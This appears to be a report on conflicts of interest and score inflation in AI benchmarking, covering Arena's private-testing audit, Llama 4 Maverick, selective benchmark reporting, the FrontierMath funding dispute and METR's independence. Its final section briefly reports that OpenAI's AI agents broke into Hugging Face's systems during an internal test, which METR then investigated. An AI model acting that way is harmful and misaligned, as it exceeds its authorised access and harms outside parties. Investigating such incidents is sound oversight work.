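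An evaluator can also affect a model's score by choosing when to release a new version of its benchmark. Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release, when interest is highest. If version 5 had come out a few weeks earlier, Astra's launch-day coverage would have carried a score of 57 instead of 61. With nine versions between January and November, an evaluator would have many chances to time a change in a lab's favor, though nothing indicates that Artificial Analysis did so.

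Evaluators may find it easiest to please customers through what they emphasize. Artificial Analysis' *Articles* (2026) lists twelve headlines from mid-September to early October, nine of them about new models. Six of the nine are good news for the lab: Claude Opus 5.5 "takes the top spot", Google is "back", OpenAI's cheaper models "push the cost efficiency frontier", and Mistral has made France home to the best model outside the US and China. The other three are neutral, such as "Benchmarking Grok 4.7". The headlines may all be accurate, and a company has little reason to write about a dull release. The articles can also be blunter than the headlines, and one reported Claude Fable 5.1's higher cost per task. But almost any new model is best at something, and a reader who sees only the headlines will get the version that each lab would have chosen.

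An evaluator can also be biased without wanting to be. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines companies that sell labs training data and also rank labs' models, with Scale AI as its main example. In its simulation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played such a company. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set. The two then judged both new models' responses to 805 other questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred its own only 51% of the time.

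The post concludes that both judges favoured their own pupils, GPT-4o slightly more than Claude. The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, because the formula measures each judge's bias against the other judge's verdicts, and both results come from the same gap of 93 votes. Claude's pupil may have been better and GPT-4o generous to its own, or the two pupils may have been equally good and only Claude biased. Real data companies also use human experts, who would vary more than a single model does. Still, the judges disagreed in the direction one would expect from familiarity, and by enough to matter. GPT-4o's verdicts put its own pupil seven Elo points ahead, while Claude's put Claude's pupil ahead by 81.

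This matters for the Intelligence Index even though Artificial Analysis doesn't sell training data. Surge AI wrote the GDP.pdf test and Scale AI co-wrote the questions behind HLE-Diamond. The two tests make up 15% of the index, and both companies earn money by helping labs improve their models. If a lab has bought a lot of work from either company, its model may already be familiar with what that company's experts consider a good answer. The post suggests that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing such relationships. Artificial Analysis partly does this by listing its backers, but none of the three companies' pages shows which labs pay it and how much.

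### How far a written policy can be trusted

A company's own documents are good evidence for facts it would rather not advertise, because it has no reason to make such facts up. Artificial Analysis, for example, discloses that one of its investors sits on OpenAI's board, and Vals discloses that it licenses questions similar to those on its test.

Published methods can also expose weaknesses in the scores. Vals says that when it runs a benchmark three times, it calculates error bars from the differences between the runs. Those bars leave out the luck involved in which tasks are on the test. On the hypothetical 132-task test with an easy half and a hard half, where three attempts at each task gave a full standard error of about 3.3 points, the published bar would be about 2 points on average. A reader who saw only the chart might mistake a lead due to chance for a real one.

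Evaluators' documents show what their rules are, but they are much weaker evidence that staff follow them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that takes donations from labs, has fuller rules than any of the three companies. According to *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation names all its donors. Board members and staff with a personal interest in a lab, including shares or a pending job, can't take part in decisions about it. Sponsors can't delay a result, and the foundation must publish within 30 days of a model's release, or of finishing the test if the model is already public. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

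The same policy limits any evaluation run to $10,000, but the foundation's two runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 and $19,000. The foundation may have made an exception, counted costs more narrowly, or forgotten to update a limit set when tests were cheaper. The discrepancy looks harmless, and outsiders can see it only because the costs are published. A promise to keep sales staff away from rankings would be much harder to check, because breaking it would not change any published number.

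*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit by outside researchers, reported a private-testing policy that Arena hadn't disclosed. The researchers had to work from data rather than documents, and Arena disputes much of the paper.

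## Statistical audits of published scores

Researchers who can't see an evaluator's contracts or emails can still study its scores. The best-known attempt is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena released in April 2025. It analyzed records of about two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a lab whose models Arena ranks. The paper discloses that they started the project because one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Cohere therefore had a reason to want Arena to look unfair. But most of the records came from data Arena had released, so others could check much of the work.

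### How the researchers found private tests

Arena leaves unreleased models out of the data it publishes. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the live site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed the model to that company.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 unreleased Meta models being tested on Arena shortly before the company launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found 16 more from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. Reka, a start-up, had one, and university labs had none.

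The method is crude because models are sometimes wrong about who made them. The three months also included a big Meta launch, so Meta's lead over the other labs may not be typical. But Arena didn't dispute that labs test many versions. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

### What the best of 27 tries is worth

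A rating calculated from a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose a lab enters 27 equally good variants of a model, each rating has a standard error of 10 points, and the lab publishes only the highest. Each variant has about a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 19.5 points too high. The chance that none of them does is 0.975^27, or about one half, so the published rating is at least 19.5 points too high about half the time. On average, it is 20 points too high.

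On Arena's scale, a one-point rating gap between closely matched models changes the expected vote share by about 0.14 percentage points, so a standard error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes. With 3,000 votes, it falls to about 6.3 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement, 1,200 votes each | Average overstatement, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
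| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few tries. With a 20-point advantage, voters would prefer the higher-rated model only 53% of the time, but leaderboard scores are so close that 20 points can move a model several places.

The researchers tested this on Arena. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The experiment illustrates the problem well, but a single pair can't show how large the effect usually is.

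Votes cast after release gradually reduce the overstatement, because the lab didn't use them to choose the variant and their errors average out to zero. If a model's rating is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, another 1,200 votes bring the expected overstatement down to 10 points, and a total of 3,600 new votes bring it down to 5. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once. But buyers and journalists look at a model most closely at launch, when there are few new votes.

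### Who gets the data

A lab that runs its own model for Arena receives the requests that visitors send to that model. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated each developer's share of this data from its share of comparisons. By this estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, an average of less than 0.4% each.

Private testing was one cause of the imbalance. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena showed some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, Google and OpenAI each had a model in 34% of comparisons, while Reka never got above 3.3%. Arena also retired models without announcing it. The researchers counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, but Arena's public list named only 47.

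To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of their training examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
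|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's reported gain of "up to 112%" is a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, so the best version only matched Llama. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Training on Arena's data apparently made the model better at the kind of requests Arena receives, but not more knowledgeable.

A leading lab would probably gain much less from Arena data. The version trained without it lost three quarters of its contests, so it had a lot of room to improve, and OpenAI already has a huge number of conversations from ChatGPT. But the researchers did not try to find the best training mix, and they believe some labs have five to ten times as much Arena data as the experiment used. Fresh data is also useful because requests recur. About 7% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

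### Arena's reply

Arena published a reply to six of the paper's claims. Its strongest objection was to a simulation in which private testing raised a model's score by about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena pointed out that the researchers had drawn the scores from a bell curve, and that the width they chose for the curve determined the result. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models and real voting data, and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

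Arena is right that luck alone adds far less than 100 points. Its figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table above, which ignores ties. But the 11 points are based on 3,000 votes, and Arena's current policy allows a rating after 1,000, when the figure would be about 19.

Arena also argued that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a lab find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The paper's later version reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, though one of its summary boxes still gives 100 points from 10. Real differences probably account for most of the 50 points. If the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points and each measurement had a standard error of 10, the best of 20 would score about 50 points above the average variant, and about 43 of those points would be real. A lab that released that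 variant would give its customers a model that voters prefer, with a score inflated by only about 7 points.

Picking a better variant can be unfair even though it doesn't bias the score. A lab that enters one model gets no help in choosing, and can rank below a lab whose typical model is worse.

Arena denied giving anyone preferential treatment. It said any developer could test as many models as Arena had room for, and that large labs tested more because they made more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers had counted only four from Cohere, but their count covered only the main leaderboard and ended in March. They said those four were part of their experiments and that Cohere had never tested privately before. Labs could benefit from Arena's policy only if they knew about it, and neither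 side has shown which labs did.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had kept its policy secret. Arena pointed to rules from March 2024, in which LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, wrote that the leaderboard would include only models that outsiders could use. But in the same reply Arena promised to "explicitly state" that labs could test several variants, so it evidently hadn't been explicit before. It was public that labs could test models privately, but much less clear that they could enter many variants and publish one.

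Arena's other three objections were narrower:

- It complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error for the two identical models, which overlapped. The later version includes them. But a lab that always publishes the higher of two scores still gains about 6 points on average, even if the margins overlap.
- It put open models' share of comparisons at 40.9%, not 8.8%. The low figure covers only fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree.
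- It objected that the 112% gain came from Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge and no human votes. This is correct, so the figure doesn't show how much a lab would gain on the leaderboard. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its results closely matched Arena's human rankings, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that might not hold for a model trained on Arena's data.

Singh, Nan and colleagues revised *The Leaderboard Illusion* but kept its main conclusions. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, with an abstract that no longer named Meta, Google or OpenAI. The researchers' slides presented the same four findings, on private testing, unequal access to data, training on that data and the removal of models.

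### Llama 4 Maverick

Users noticed one discrepancy without a statistical audit. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an experimental version of it ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the version as experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. When they tried the public model, they noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version.

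In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the site and promised to change its rules.

The rating may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental model, but Meta's customers were getting a different model, so more votes would not have fixed the problem.

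The case also weakens Arena's argument that private testing simply helps labs find their best models. Arena responded to the paper by saying it was good if testing helped models suit the preferences of millions of people, The Decoder reported. But a model that wins votes with emojis and enthusiasm may be no better at reviewing contracts, which a company like Harvey needs.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

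Arena has since changed its policy several times. An interim version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, required models to stay unchanged while on the leaderboard. In September 2025, LMArena (2025) stated outright that all labs could test multiple variants before release, as Arena had promised.

That month, Arena also began to label some scores "preliminary", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had originally promised to label a score only if a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had 2,000 new votes. The actual rule is stricter in that it covers every model tested anonymously before release, but the label stays until there are "enough" new votes, a number Arena doesn't define.

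Arena's April version let labs choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The version in force in late October 2026 drops that line but keeps the written confirmation for early releases. A lab could have used a system prompt to make its model friendlier to voters, but Arena doesn't explain the change.

The paper made five recommendations, and the October policy from Arena follows about half of them.

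| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted. The lab gets the results privately and can withdraw a model |
| Limit each lab's private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Labs can test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
| Show models in comparisons more fairly | Mostly adopted. Public models usually have an equal chance, with exceptions |
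| List every retired model | Adopted for models retired from comparisons |

The changes make a model's eventual score more accurate, since new votes reduce the effect of luck and the written confirmation discourages a repeat of the Maverick case. They do less to reduce the advantage of testing many variants, and the public still can't see the variants that lost.

### Later checks on leaderboards

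Nobody appears to have repeated the count of private models, but later researchers have examined how much hidden testing a published lead could withstand. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked open models by their scores on fixed tests. They checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers to see whether the higher-ranked model was measurably better.

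In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models, the lead was too small to rule out chance, even if nobody had tested any variants in private. Hidden testing therefore hardly matters for most neighbouring models, but it did matter for the top model. Its lead would still have been convincing if its developer had tried up to about 13 to 17 variants, but not if it had tried 27, as Meta did on Arena.

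These limits depend on how similar the variants are. On a fixed test, versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their luck is likely to vary less than that of unrelated models. Yang and Chen estimated that 27 related variants give as much chance of a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity should reduce that chance much less on Arena, where each variant gets different requests and voters.

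Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing a tiny share of the votes could change which models ranked highest on Arena. They looked for the votes whose removal would change the rankings most, so the result is a worst case.

### Labs' own scores on a science test

Self-reported scores are easier to audit, since an outsider can run the same test and compare the results. Epoch AI did this on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, with one model from each of eight labs.

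| Model | Lab's figure | Epoch's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. Even Llama 4 Maverick's figure, from the same launch as the Arena episode, was within the margin of error.

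The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations but weak evidence against small ones, because Epoch's test would have flagged a model only if its lab's figure was about four to six points too high. Most of that margin allows for luck in which questions the benchmark includes, but the labs and Epoch used the same questions, so the margin should be narrower.

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used another evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that labs reported, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. If labs' scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher only about 6% of the time. The labs might have used better prompts or published the best of several runs, and Epoch found no sign of deliberate inflation. An extra point doesn't matter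 much unless a buyer is comparing models that are a point apart, as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were.

GPQA scores are also easy to check because the questions are public and the answers are fixed, so a lab that exaggerated its score would risk getting caught. Epoch's result doesn't show whether scores are accurate on private tests or on long tasks that depend on the harness.

### Choosing which tests to show

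A lab can mislead buyers with accurate scores by publishing only the flattering ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements.

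The developers had wholly or partly written 36 of the benchmarks they used to promote their own models. OpenAI had written ten of those it cited. Announcements also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 54% of the announcements that cited it presented it as one. Others used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

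Choosing which tests to report produces the same kind of bias as choosing among variants. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and the measured gap between them on each has a standard error of 4 points. If one lab publishes only its five best comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 5 points on average. The other lab could claim a similar lead using five different tests, and both labs' published scores would be correct.

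Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements serve more to tell a story of progress than to provide standard measurements. Their data supports the claim that the benchmarks aren't standard measurements, since a buyer often can't find the same test in two labs' announcements. It's weaker evidence of cherry-picking, because they recorded only the scores labs published, not the tests labs ran and left out. Some tests also appear only once because the sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, and a lab without a video model has no use for a video test. They left out the longer technical documents that labs publish alongside announcements, which may contain more of the same scores.

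Labs also don't seem to drop a test when outsiders find faults in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after the review. Labs may have thought the remaining questions were still useful, or they may have cited the benchmark because their rivals did.

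### Motive

The same data often fits several explanations. Meta could have tested the same 27 variants to get a lucky score, to make a normal choice between finished candidates or to collect free feedback from Arena's visitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that labs usually end up with several versions of a model and have to pick one.

Arena's motives are just as hard to infer. It showed the leading labs' models more often, which might have been favouritism. But visitors also prefer good answers, and this was the reason Arena gave. The payments it now gets for evaluations can't explain the pattern, because they began later. Arena may still have wanted to please labs that brought it unreleased models, since those models attracted visitors and attention.

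The paper suggests that some of the problems came from small design choices and concessions to large developers, but its conclusion accuses leading labs of "apparent willful participation" in gaming the scores. The counts don't establish that anyone intended this. Yang and Chen make no claim about whether any developer tested models in secret. They recommend that leaderboards ask each developer how many candidates it tried and how it picked them, though they note that a declared number wouldn't prove that the developer had followed the rules. Outsiders would need internal messages, contracts or accounts from the people involved to find out why a lab or an evaluator acted as it did.

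## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for by a lab it measured

In one dispute, over a mathematics test called FrontierMath, outsiders eventually got accounts from the people involved. OpenAI had paid for the test, owned the questions and used a new model's score to promote it. Epoch AI, which created and ran the test, later published the main terms of the deal.

### How the funding came out

Epoch presented FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems that could not have been in any model's training data. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them. A typical problem would take a specialist hours to solve, but a program could check the answer. The best models of the time solved about 2%. Epoch didn't name OpenAI as the benchmark's funder.

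On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model with a chart that put its score on FrontierMath at 25.2% and the previous best at 2.0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch updated its paper the same day with a line thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The line did not mention funding or access to the questions.

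In January a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that the contributing mathematicians had not heard about OpenAI's role. The contractor wrote that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made mistakes and "should have pushed harder" for openness, particularly with the mathematicians.

Others blamed OpenAI. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of AI companies' claims, who thought OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to look closer to human-level AI than it was. Marcus wanted the company to explain its arrangement with Epoch and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI hadn't answered Meyer's question about that when he published. Nat McAleese, an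 OpenAI employee, later wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

### What OpenAI's money had bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the fullest account of the contract. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any lab's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI could stop rival labs from getting them.

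Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who was paying. It asked before the November announcement and got an answer shortly before the o3 launch. So in practice OpenAI decided when the public would learn of its role, and the news came out alongside o3's record score. Epoch didn't explain the delay, which could have been caused by a publicity decision or a slow legal department.

Epoch is to blame for part of the silence. By its own account, its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them never heard even that. According to a footnote, Nat Friedman, an investor in Artificial Analysis, had paid for a pilot version.

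The other protection was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a lab has kept such a promise. Even a lab that kept it could run each new version of its model on the problems and continue with whichever version scored best. McAleese's statement, if accurate, rules this out for o3, but the agreement as Besiroglu described it covered only training.

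### The held-out set that wasn't ready

Epoch's main safeguard was the held-out set. If a lab has trained on the solutions it owns, its model should do much better on those problems than on problems whose solutions it has never seen. An evaluator that withholds some solutions can compare the two scores and publish both, even if the lab paid for everything.

This set was still unfinished when OpenAI published its 25% figure, so Epoch couldn't yet use it to verify the result. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was in development and that, although he believed OpenAI's figure, Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out problems. Epoch's fuller account also described the set as unfinished. Besiroglu's apology, however, described it as already allowing Epoch to verify OpenAI's results.

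OpenAI was also going to receive the held-out questions, though not the solutions. Withholding the solutions would prevent a lab from training on the official answers, but not from hiring mathematicians to solve the problems or practising on similar ones.

### Epoch tests the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% on Epoch's own test. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dated the result to 18 April and reported that newer OpenAI models already did better on the same test. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*, reported OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the released model for speed.

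Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's December test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power on each problem, or a different set of problems. An early version of the test had 180 problems, and Epoch used 290 in its own run.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved 29. Even if the larger set contained all 180 original problems and o3 failed every added one, it would have solved 29 of the 180, or 16%, still far below 25%. Luck can't explain the gap either, because the standard error of the difference between the two scores is only about 4 points. Most of the gap must come from the model, the harness and the computing power used.

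OpenAI had hinted at this in December. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, saying on the launch livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it could use a lot of computing on each problem. The December chart also showed a lower figure, which matched what Epoch later found.

Extra computing allows longer reasoning or repeated attempts, and repeated attempts help a lot on this test. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported that the best single run by any model had solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved in at least one run by any model.

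Epoch's 10% result also depends on its test settings. In November 2025 it raised its limit from 100,000 to a million tokens per problem because models kept hitting it. The o3 test presumably ran under the old limit, so a customer willing to pay for longer runs might have got a higher score from the released model than Epoch did.

### Who holds which questions now

OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, known as Tier 4, and the original 300 became Tiers 1–3. Epoch has published 12 of the 350 as samples and tests models on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from early 2026, gives the exact division and the scores of an OpenAI model that Epoch tested before release.

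| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, where only Epoch has the solution | 42% | 55% |

The Tier 4 arrangement protects the test better because Epoch also withholds the questions, so a lab sees them only when Epoch tests its model.

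Epoch found neither gap in the table statistically significant, but this is limited reassurance. Only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 have held-out solutions, so the 10-point gap there has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if OpenAI's model had scored about 15 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. A held-out set of this size can reveal that a model has memorised the answers, but it would probably miss an advantage of five or ten points.

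The comparison also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, and in Tier 4 they probably aren't. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described this as "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5 Pro had shown the same pattern. If the held-out problems are easier, the comparison could miss a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI had. Testing a model from another lab, which has seen neither group, on the same split would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

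The rankings provide better evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic, which doesn't have OpenAI's access, took the lead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 about 75%, both in Epoch's standard harness. Any advantage OpenAI still had from its access was smaller than the difference between the two labs' models.

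Keeping the questions secret caused a problem unrelated to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). An AI-assisted review had found the errors a year and a half after the test came out. Outside mathematicians would probably have spotted many of them sooner if they could have read the problems.

### Disclosure since 2025

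After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has mostly done so. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a 2025 comparison in which GPT-5 Pro beat a Google model by one problem, stated that OpenAI had funded the test and held 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch also disclosed that xAI had supplied computing credits and paid for a test of Grok 4, which scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result whatever it was.

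Epoch AI also keeps a public list of its funders and paid work, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

Epoch AI's newer tests depend less on a lab's goodwill. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch owns outright, consists of questions that no mathematician has answered, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, anyone can buy these programs, but as of July 2026 only OpenAI had. Buyers have a real advantage because they can check their own attempts as often as they like, but they can't buy the answers because nobody has them.

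In September 2026 Epoch released a test that directly addresses the problem behind the o3 episode. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test's 68 unsolved problems, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for a score of 3%. Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and Astra solved five problems in all, or 7%. The whole effort cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Epoch put the extra solutions in a separate table and insisted that the score was still 3%, whereas the higher number was the headline for o3 in December 2024.

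OpenAI's labels for its FrontierMath scores have improved in one respect. When it reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on Tiers 1–3, it said that the model had a Python tool and was using maximum reasoning effort. But its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra list a Tier 4 score of 97.6% without mentioning that OpenAI funded the benchmark or holds some of the questions, although the page has 17 footnotes on other matters. OpenAI doesn't name the tester for that score, but it was probably Epoch, because the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected Tier 4, which is more than OpenAI is known to hold.

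Press coverage can also omit the disclosure. The opening of The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported the record and credited Epoch's testing but didn't mention OpenAI's funding. Epoch had stated how the problems were divided in its own post about the result.

### Hidden funding, unequal access and a false score

Much of the anger in January 2025 treated these as one offence, but the evidence for them is very different.

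Epoch has admitted the hidden funding. The secrecy wronged the mathematicians most, since some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI. It also misled readers who thought no lab was involved in FrontierMath. But it didn't change anyone's score, and a lab can pay for an honest test.

Unequal access is just as well established. OpenAI had questions and solutions that Google and Anthropic didn't have, and its contract let it withhold them from rivals. Nobody has shown that OpenAI benefited from this access. The held-out results and Anthropic's lead in 2026 suggest that any benefit was small, but they concern models later than the version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024, which was never tested on Epoch's held-out set.

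No evidence has emerged that OpenAI invented the 25% or trained o3 on the answers. Glazer thought the figure was honest, and labs' own scores on GPQA were close to Epoch AI's measurements. The figure still misled people, as Meta's Maverick entry on Arena did, because the version that earned the score was not the one customers later got. OpenAI did mention the heavy computing at the time, but most people presumably remembered only the chart.

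### Reading the 25% figure in December 2024

An application developer who saw the chart that month could have learned from the livestream that the score came from an expensive setting, and from the latest version of Epoch's paper that OpenAI had given "support". The developer would not have learned from either source that OpenAI owned the questions and had most of the answers, or that the held-out set was unfinished. The developer also could not have known that the o3 on sale four months later would score about 10% in an outside test.

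The developer also couldn't have looked at the problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 forum post, argues that not seeing them makes the scores very hard to interpret, because some problems had turned out to be unexpectedly easy for AI. A jump from 2% to 25% could mean that o3 had begun to reason like a researcher, or that it had solved the easy quarter of the test.

Few companies need research mathematics, so most would have read the score as a sign of general reasoning ability. For a company that did need it, the difference between the two figures affects cost. At 25%, a model needs four attempts on average per solved problem, and at 10% it needs ten, so each solved problem costs two and a half times as much at the lower rate if each attempt costs the same. But attempts at the "aggressive" setting would have cost more than ordinary ones, and the chart showed only the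 success rate, so a developer planning a product around o3 had no way to work out which version would have cost less per solved problem.

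## Safety evaluators: who controls access and publication

OpenAI had influence over FrontierMath because it had paid for the benchmark. METR, a safety-testing nonprofit, takes no payment from AI companies, so its dealings with them show how much an evaluator still depends on labs that don't pay it.

METR isn't short of money. In August 2026 it announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which CNBC (2026) compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But donors can't supply unreleased models, internal records or conversations with the engineers who built a system. METR acknowledged the problem in a disclosure, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that work with unreleased models and free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed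 that it works out of a research centre that hosts some lab staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with lab employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

### Six days at OpenAI

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions they worked under in unusual detail.

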